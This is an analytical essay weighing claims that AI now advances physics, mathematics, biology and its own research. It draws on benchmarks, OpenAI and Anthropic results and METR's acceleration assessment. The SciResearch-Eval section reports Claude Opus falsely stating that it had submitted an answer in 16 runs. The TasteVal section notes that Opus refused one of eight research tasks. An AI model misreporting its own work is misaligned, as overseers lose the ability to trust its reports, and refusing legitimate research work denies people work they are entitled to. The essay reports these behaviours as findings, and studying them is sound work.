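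The team graded only the final answers. Where an answer would naturally be a formula, they gave the agent values for the variables, along with some irrelevant values, and asked for a number. This avoided using a second AI model as a judge. Each agent had eight hours for most problems and attempted the full set once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without | Cost of all 50, with search |
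|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 at list price |

Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at a cost of about $2.33 per problem attempted. The score comes from a single run, so its 95 percent confidence interval extends from about 90 percent to nearly 100, and Astra's lead over Opus is less certain than it looks in the table. No agent solved the remaining problem, which was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve and which depended partly on a play on words in the question. The weaker agents made errors that an expert would have spotted. Gemini and GLM, for example, found the Page time paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

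Astra first scored in the high eighties, according to a post by Suvrat Raju, one of the project's coordinators, that Clark read out in Bangkok. When the team showed the contributors the apparent mistakes, the contributors found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. Raising the score to 98 percent takes five or six problems, which suggests that about one expert answer in ten was wrong. Reviewing only the answers that disagree with the key can inflate a score, because a wrong answer that matches a wrong key goes unnoticed. That is unlikely here, because two independent mistakes would have to produce the same unguessable number. Ansari, Sun and colleagues had experts re-grade the leading physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), and also found broken evaluations and scores close to the maximum.

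Clark told his audience that an AI could never have read the answers. Chandra and colleagues, more cautiously, say they know of no public source for the answers at the time of testing but cannot rule out a leak, because some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

The 50 problems leave out most of what a theoretical physicist does. According to the team, physicists reach a problem like these only after they have built a theory, decided what to ask of it and turned the question into a concrete calculation. A good researcher who finds a question too hard will look for an easier one that is just as interesting, but in the team's experience agents are poor at changing direction like this. When agents had to invent problems, they focused on details that a physicist might find dull. The team had no measurements for these impressions and acknowledged that others might have had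 different experiences. They also wrote that AI agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

Scores fall when graders look at the reasoning as well as the result. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 63 problems in deriving published results and 43 in working out what follows when a theory's conditions change, and graded the steps as well as the answers. Accuracy on whole problems was 49 to 68 percent for the derivations and, without tools, 19 to 74 percent for the changed theories. Most models did better on the changed theories with tools, but conceptual errors and gaps in the arguments remained.

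### Mathematics

AI systems have answered mathematical questions that nobody had answered before. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant to prove.

Clark's most famous example concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest, and a vortex narrows and spins ever faster while the fluid's total energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the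 proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize it in Lean.

OpenAI's staff steered the search for the proof but did not write it. They began on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the Clay problems had fallen, and assigned some groups of agents to prove the conjecture and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents soon settled a related question about fluids without friction. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to share each group's best ideas with the others, including the group that succeeded. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported that Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compared the role to that of a bumblebee "cross-pollinating across different groups". The effort cost "millions of dollars", according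 to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The agents also built on a human strategy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their construction needed a force that was too irregular for the prize problem, so it remained to make the force smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic did this for frictionless fluids, also with AI models, before OpenAI's agents did it for Navier–Stokes. Clark said that in many cases AI systems had supplied the core insights, which is a fair description of this example if it allows that some of the insights came from people.

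His second example, the Jacobian conjecture, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of n complex numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture, as stated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026), was that whenever this determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map reverses the first. The one-variable case is easy, because a polynomial with constant slope is a straight line. A counterexample in more variables is a map with a nonzero constant determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only algebra, although finding one is very hard.

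In July, Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5, and others had verified it by the next morning (Fortune, 2026). Explaining it took more work, and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote his post to make sense of the example after it was already clear that it was correct.

Clark also mentioned "several open Erdős problems", which are among the many questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. The site *Erdős problems in the AI era* lists 1,221 of them, 576 of which are resolved, but it does not record what AI contributed to each, so the count is weak evidence of AI's contribution. Quanta Magazine (2026) noted that a widely used list changed 111 problems from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but that some of these had older solutions that people had only just rediscovered or verified.

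The unit distance problem is better evidence. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only a little faster than n. OpenAI published a counterexample in May 2026. According to The Decoder, human researchers adapted its central technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture, which shows that the proof contained an idea other people could apply.

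Before these results, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI in an interview that models had "not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required". That is no longer a fair description, although much of the models' creativity consists of combining ideas from distant fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer wrote that he recognised one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems.

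Sauer was reacting to the results OpenAI had released on 6 October, eleven days before Clark spoke. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI said it had solved 63 percent of the problems in full and special cases of another 27 percent. One paper proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out, cannot lie in the outer quarter of the strip where they might have been. Almost all the results came from one agent working from one prompt, according to OpenAI's account in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), so they needed much less steering than Navier–Stokes had a month earlier. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated the average cost at $100 to $1,000.

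The release also allows a rough estimate of the model's success rate. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, and its model produced a result on 9 percent of them and a full solution on about 6 percent. Lean certificates covered 42 percent of the results. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for difficult mathematics.

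Much bigger results followed Clark's examples. On 20 November Alpöge, working with unreleased Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), published in early December, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of human results over the previous decade, which is evidence against some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples.

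The count includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance, and djbinder does not claim that the systems worked alone. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* pages set a stricter standard for its benchmark of unsolved problems, calling a problem "solved by AI" only if the core ideas unambiguously came from an AI system. Epoch AI once withheld the label because an author said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Even under this standard, its *About FrontierMath* had concluded by July that AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics.

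Humans still largely chose which problems mattered and worked out what the proofs meant. Tao compared AI proofs to machines that lift the weights for you at the gym, because mathematicians learn from the effort of solving a problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) he expected some of the ideas to prove useful once mathematicians had understood them.

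### Viruses, drugs and laboratory robots

Clark said that researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch, but he named no study. The best-known result fitting that description is from September 2025, when Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that 16 complete viral genomes designed with AI had produced working viruses. All 16 are bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, not people. "From scratch" slightly overstates the result, because the designs were based on a well-studied natural phage. The researchers chose that phage as the starting point, selected which designs to test and did the laboratory work.

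The model they used, Evo, was trained on genomes and is not a general-purpose system like Claude or ChatGPT. This weakens Clark's point that most of his examples rely on one frontier model. His point holds for the mathematics and physics, but his strongest biological examples depend on specialised tools, some of them several years old.

The drugs already in trials are older still, since a compound takes years to reach patients. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is probably the clearest case of AI contributing to both main steps of drug discovery, finding the protein to target and designing the molecule. The company tested it on 71 people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In results published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while the 17 on placebo could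 breathe out 20 less. This is encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial was mainly a test of safety. Chemists made and tested the candidate molecules, and doctors ran the trial.

Other results have been mixed. BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 came from a similar programme and failed to beat placebo on its measures of benefit in 2023. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger, met its main goals in two large late-stage trials that the drugmaker Takeda reported in December 2025. Its design relied heavily on simulations of how molecules bind, and machine learning played a supporting role, so whether AI designed it "in large part" depends on what counts as AI. These results show that computers can help design useful drugs, but not that AI-designed drugs succeed more often than others.

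Clark's third example, laboratory robots, does involve general-purpose models. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in which GPT-5 ran tests in Ginkgo's automated laboratory, choosing mixtures for making a common test protein outside living cells and using the measurements to choose the next ones. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the protein cost 40 percent less to make than with the previous best method. People set the goal, prepared the chemicals and kept the equipment supplied. The model was improving a known process toward one clear numerical target, which is useful but an easier kind of science than finding out how something works.

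An older case shows what can go wrong when the goal is less clear. In 2023 a team led from Berkeley reported in *Nature* that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted over 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that it had discovered no new materials. Many of the products seemed to be known compounds, or disordered versions of them, that the automated analysis had misread. The A-Lab used much weaker AI than the systems of 2026. Its robots had mixed and heated the powders well enough, but the chemists disputed what they had made.

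### Whether agents notice a flawed simulator

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested this kind of judgement directly. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California gave AI agents the routine job of heating one side of a plate and working out how well the material conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how quickly it loses heat to the air. An agent receives the readings from one experiment, may design four more, and fits the readings with a simulator. For each property, it must report a range that it is 95 percent sure contains the true value. The "real" plate is a more detailed simulation than the one the agent uses, so the researchers know the right answers exactly.

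In some tasks, the agent's simulator leaves out part of the physics, such as a hidden glued joint in the plate or a thermal conductivity that rises as the plate warms. In one case with a joint, the best fit looks almost perfect but gives a conductivity 12 percent too low, and the only clue is a pattern in the small remaining errors.

The scoring rule punishes unjustified confidence. On a logarithmic scale, the score for a range from l to u is

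(u − l) + 40 × (the distance by which the range misses the true value),

and lower is better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range from 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025. A vague but honest range from 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, and a confident wrong one from 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66.

When the simulator lacked real physics, the ranges from Claude Fable 5.2 contained the true value 99 percent of the time and those from GPT-6 Astra 94 percent, so both models' ranges were about as reliable as stated. The figure was 62 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, whose exam score Clark quoted, at its default setting, and 20 percent for the weakest of the nine models. Most of the models did well on the other traps, such as data too weak to settle the answer, so general carelessness does not explain the failures.

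The better models took different measurements. In one task where the material conducted better as it warmed, Opus heated every sample strongly and reported a conductivity of 1.2, with a range from 0.80 to 1.75. Astra also ran experiments with gentler heating, where the simulator's assumption was nearly true, and correctly reported 0.70. Astra often did this without identifying the missing physics, which it named in 66 percent of such runs, compared with 35 percent for Opus. Even when Opus named the missing physics, its ranges contained the true value only 77 percent of the time.

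Telling the Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges made no difference. Describing Astra's strategy to them brought their estimates closer to the truth but also narrowed their ranges, which still often missed it. Opus did recover at maximum reasoning effort. Its ranges then contained the truth 93 percent of the time, but it wrote about 20 times as much text. It also showed a new fault, reaching the conversation length limit without submitting an answer in 33 of 198 runs. In 16 of those, it stated that it had submitted one.

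The test shows that the best models of late 2026 could recognise and work around a misleading instrument, and that a model with an excellent exam score could fail to do so. A laboratory that checked only predictions would have missed the wrong values, because the current Claude models and Astra predicted the next measurement correctly in every run with missing physics, even when the properties they reported were wrong. The test covered one problem in one field, with no physical apparatus and no human experimenters for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI agents are better or worse than laboratory staff.

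### How quickly an answer can be checked

A fast and reliable check helps AI in two ways. First, companies can use it to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that led to a right answer, so the process needs a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. The Straits Times describes mathematics as ideally suited to this, unlike philosophy or creative writing. Lean can provide that signal thousands of times a day without a mathematician checking the work.

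Second, a low success rate is acceptable when results can be checked quickly. OpenAI's model fully solved fewer than one in ten of the problems it tried in October, but a failed proof wastes little more than computing time. A drug company with the same success rate would have to test thousands of compounds on patients to find the few hundred that worked.

Theoretical physics is in between. A computer can compare two numbers immediately, but when Astra and the answer key disagreed, the contributors had to recheck their calculations to see which was right. In an experimental science there may be no answer key, and a wrong result can look like a right one until someone repeats the work with a different method, as happened with the A-Lab.

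Clark's second premise is therefore true of mathematics, and by December it was an understatement. It is also true of calculation in theoretical physics, but less clearly true of choosing what to calculate. In biology and chemistry, he showed that AI contributes to frontier research, but in his best cases people directed specialised tools and did most of the laboratory work. AI may be doing better science in those fields than the record shows, because the evidence there takes much longer to collect. A drug that an AI system designed in autumn 2026 is still years away from the trial that will show whether it works.

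## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Clark's third premise moves from science in general to AI research. He told the IMF that frontier science "implicitly tests for one of the last frontiers of AI capability: creativity". He expects a system with that ability to use it in many other fields, "including certainly AI research itself". That would make possible recursive self-improvement, the loop that Good described in 1965.

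### From theorems to AI research

A correct proof of a famous conjecture shows that a system can reach new results, but reveals less about how it reached them. With thousands of attempts and a fast way to check them, as in OpenAI's October release, a system can produce a historic result even if most of its ideas are bad. The same approach would achieve far less in a field where each attempt takes a week on expensive chips.

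Mathematicians also usually know the question from the start. Anyone who worked on the Riemann hypothesis knew what would count as success, and generations of mathematicians had agreed that it mattered. A researcher at an AI company has to decide which of many possible changes to a model's training should get the next month of computing time, and may wait months to learn whether the choice was right. Clark's step from solving problems to choosing them is less safe for AI models than for people. The step feels natural because the two abilities often go together in people, but a model can do very well at one task and badly at a similar one.

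Clark had raised a version of this objection in May, in *Automating AI Research* (2026), where he wrote that mathematics and computer science might be "unusual domains that are oddly amenable to AI-driven invention". He did not repeat the caveat in Bangkok.

Clark's May essay also contains a better argument, which hardly depends on AI being creative. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. But most of the time, Clark argued, researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, fix what breaks and make it bigger again. AI systems might therefore advance the field without radical ideas of their own, though more slowly than with them.

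Clark's evidence that AI is speeding up its own development was strong on engineering. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the training of a small language model as much as possible. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, and a human researcher is expected to need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The models did less well on PostTrainBench, which measures how well they can turn a raw open model into a useful one. The best systems scored 25 to 28 percent in April, compared with 51 percent for versions made by human researchers.

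### TasteVal

The most direct test of the third premise appeared shortly before the lecture. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark measures the last two. Jaffe and Sherburn, who work at P-Zero Research, wrote eight tasks to resemble the work of a leading AI company, on subjects including choosing training data, fine-tuning models and defending them against hostile prompts.

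They keep the tasks secret but published one they did not use. It supplies about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages, with cookie notices and spam mixed in. The researcher must choose 500 million tokens to train a small model, which then has to predict good text in all nine languages equally well. The raw text includes 1.2 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher has to decide how much Zulu to repeat, how strictly to filter the German, and which of these questions to test with an experiment.

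To separate judgement from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip or after 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. The 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, had the same limits and the same coding agent, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

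The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a given score / computing time the model needs to reach it.

The multiplier compares how long the expert and the model took to reach the lower of their two final scores. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model passed after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first of 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.30 and a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On average, it needed about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the results differ enormously between them. Opus refused to do one of the eight, but scoring all the models on the other seven changes its result very little. The average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary.

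This supports Clark more directly than any theorem does. The standard was demanding, since it compared the model's average over six runs with the best of two or more people. The trend is even more striking, with the multiplier among leading models doubling every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025 and every three months after that.

When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the final scores, they found that the models' results relative to the experts' had doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. This is compatible with the earlier finding because progress on a task usually slows as a run goes on. If an expert gains very little in the last 20 hours, a model that is only slightly better can reach the same score in half the time. The three-month figure therefore reflects savings in computing time, and the 14.6-month figure is a better guide to how good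 the final model is.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had another Claude model sort 540 of the AI systems' official submissions by originality, from tuning a known recipe to inventing a component not found in the literature. None qualified as an invention, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20 percent tuned a known recipe, 72 percent combined published components and 8 percent modified one. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for invention, so the result doesn't show whether the models lack an ability that the experts have.

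The experts still did some things better. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could more easily mistake a lucky score for a real improvement.

The benchmark also supplies a quick and accurate score, which nearly all real research lacks. In a variant of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the older Claude Opus 5.0, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The sample is too small to be sure of the drop, and the experts the model was compared with had seen their scores. The result still suggests that the models do much worse when they have to work out for themselves what counts as progress.

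### Choosing the problem

TasteVal gives every contestant a problem, so, like mathematics, it does not test the part of research taste that involves choosing one. Three other benchmarks from the second half of 2026 come closer to testing this, and the models do worse on all of them.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. It kept only 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong views. Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for random guessing.

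*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models, which could consult the literature only up to 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but fell far behind the researchers on concrete approaches. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

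None of these tests is decisive. The first two give higher scores for agreeing with people, so a model would lose marks for an excellent idea that nobody shared. Still, their results are consistent with TheoPhysEval, which found that agents invented dull problems. Creativity seems to carry over from proofs to designing experiments, but there is little sign so far that it carries over to choosing what to study.

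An AI company can work faster even if its agents lack that last ability. If people choose the problems and agents do the rest, each good choice produces results sooner. Benchmarks alone cannot show how much sooner, because that also depends on how the company works.

### Ten times as much code

Clark's evidence from inside Anthropic was that its researchers now write almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. He presumably meant code per researcher, since growth in the total would mainly reflect hiring.

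The figure describes one input to research. Suppose a researcher spends half of a ten-day project writing code and the other half reading, thinking and discussing results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the project takes 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 days, and the researcher is 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. If coding takes up a quarter of the project, the same tenfold speedup makes the researcher 1.3 times as fast.

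Researchers can do better than this by changing how they work. When code takes little effort to write, they can test ideas they would once have skipped, though these are presumably less valuable than the ones they would have tested anyway. Some of the extra code may also be unnecessary, since a model can take 200 lines to do what a careful programmer does in 100. Experiments also need chips, so a team that writes them ten times as fast without getting more chips mostly ends up with more experiments waiting to run.

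OpenAI drew the same distinction about its own figures in September. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but it did not expect the overall pace of progress to increase as much, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

### What OpenAI's agents can finish

The same report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a model. OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

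OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), showed that the intern's abilities were uneven. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The intern could do a job of several days, but evidently could not be relied on to finish one of a few hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs. They failed 75 percent of the time at writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users, as Udinmwen (2026) also reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

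Small differences in reliability matter a lot here, because a person has to explain each task and check the result. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, explaining and checking take half an hour, and a failed attempt saves nothing. The average time saved per task is then

(success rate × 180 minutes) − 30 minutes.

At March's 23 percent success rate, the researcher saves 11 minutes. At October's 46 percent, the researcher saves 53 minutes, nearly five times as much, though the success rate only doubled. At 79 percent the saving is almost two hours, and at 25 percent it is only 15 minutes. On these assumptions, the agents became worth using for most of this work only during 2026, and for some kinds of work they were still barely worth using.

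The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. The rise from 23 to 46 percent understates the agents' improvement if researchers have started giving them more ambitious tasks, and overstates it if researchers have learned to avoid tasks the agents do badly. OpenAI's researchers plainly found the agents useful, since the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users about $23,000.

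### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the overall effect. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, less than three weeks after Clark's lecture. The main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

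METR had much better access to Anthropic than outsiders usually get. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the analysis for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined staff surveys and internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the analysis.

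The part of the evidence that outsiders can examine is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single measure of general ability. Anthropic keeps its own version. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models matter to this result. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump in the spring followed by progress at the old pace.

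The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the scores. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

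Progress can speed up without help from AI, for example when a company buys more chips. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration and thought that other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast, an 80 percent share means that AI has added 0.8 times the old rate. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, AI has added about 0.3 times the old rate.

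Most of the evidence that METR found most informative is not public, because Anthropic used its right to remove any confidential information. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where it had relied on the missing material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. METR concluded that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This conclusion bears directly on Clark's premise, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind it.

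A reader without access must therefore rely on the index, which on some analyses shows almost no acceleration, and on a careful outside group's word that the hidden evidence points the same way. The group's word is considerably better evidence than the company's own. Its conclusion also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, according to Mowshowitz.

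### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates progress in AI. The threshold is met if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic called the speed-up of its research significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR was allowed to read, where it put its central estimate slightly under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from the numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed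 the company's early warning threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It made the announcement in its amended S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based the decision "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Acting on an expectation makes sense as a safety measure, because a company that waits to observe a runaway loop may be too late to control it. But an expectation is weaker evidence for Clark's claim than an observation. Anthropic in effect forecast a dramatic speed-up, while METR thought a large one was already under way. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

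### A speed-up and a self-sustaining loop

Even a true doubling of speed would not establish recursive self-improvement. A better microscope can double the speed of a biology laboratory, but faster biology does not produce better microscopes unless someone also works on improving them. The same doubling at an AI company could fade or lead to further speedups.

Suppose a company used to need 12 months for each step of progress, AI has just halved this to six, and each step is 25 percent harder than the one before. The table shows how many months each step takes in three cases. In the first, AI doesn't speed up research any further. In the other two, each completed step produces an AI system that makes research another 10 percent or 50 percent faster.

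| Step | No further help | 10 percent faster after each step | 50 percent faster after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 11.7 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| All five | 49.2 | 39.4 | 21.5 |

If AI gives no further speedup, the company is back to its old pace by the fourth step, although without AI it would be slower still by then. A gain of 10 percent per step does create a loop, because better AI leads to better AI sooner, but the growing difficulty outweighs it and progress still slows. Progress keeps accelerating only if the gain is more than 25 percent. At 50 percent, any number of steps would fit into three years. That is absurd, so something else, such as a shortage of chips, would have to limit progress. An assessor would have reported the same doubling during the first step in all three cases.

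Economists have tried to estimate the real equivalent of that 25 percent. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues calculated that software progress would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch index raised effective research effort by about 15 percent. From the speed-ups companies had reported, they estimated the actual gain at about 9 percent, too little to meet that condition.

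Their estimate left out research taste, and TasteVal allows a rough correction. The compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the index, so each point makes experiments about 15 percent more productive (ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151). Jaffe and Sherburn added this to the model and found that the loop would sustain itself across most of the plausible range of returns to better researchers, which are also uncertain.

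This result holds only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still pays for human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of the budget. The calculation also assumes that what works on one chip works equally well at the scale of a frontier model. Jaffe and Sherburn call it a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. Still, it shows that even a few remaining human jobs in a laboratory could matter a great deal. Choosing which problem to work on is likely to be one of those jobs.

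### Clark's forecasts

Clark's predictions concern when a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement. In May he gave this a probability of about 60 percent by the end of 2028, and 30 percent if pressed for a figure for 2027. He did not expect it in 2026, though he thought a smaller model might do this as a demonstration within a year or two.

Clark kept his 2027 figure low because he thought AI research requires some creativity and unorthodox insight, which AI systems had not yet shown in a major way. The Jacobian counterexample followed in July and the Navier–Stokes proof in September, and in October he named 2027 as his best guess. If these results changed his mind, the new date depends on the link between mathematics and AI research that his May essay had questioned. TasteVal, which he covered in the same October issue of his newsletter, is better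 support for the new date, although it doesn't show that AI systems are good at choosing experiments, only that they are skilled at experiments themselves.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting whom Mowshowitz quotes, had reached similar dates by a different method, extending the trend in Anthropic's internal data. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

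Even if AI reached that point, the loop might not sustain itself, because a model could train a successor unaided that was only slightly better, as in the middle column of the table. A company's AI development could also speed up for years while people still chose the problems.

Clark said what would count against this forecast, which he never did for the singularity as a whole. He wrote in May that if no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, that would reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current technology, and people would have to invent something new to overcome it.

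## Scarcer ideas and a billion virtual scientists

In his fourth step, Clark expects AI to end the growing scarcity of ideas by adding "100s or 1000s of times as many researchers to any problem". In economists' standard equation linking research to growth, virtual scientists have a large effect if they can do everything a human scientist does, but a small one if they can only do the thinking.

### Research productivity

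When Clark told the IMF that good ideas are getting harder to find, he was alluding to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much growth a given amount of research yields:

research productivity = growth rate of ideas / effective number of researchers.

They measured the growth of ideas in the US economy by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that rising salaries would not look like more research. American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s on this measure, while TFP growth had slowed somewhat. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 41. It halved about every 13 years, so the country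 had to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

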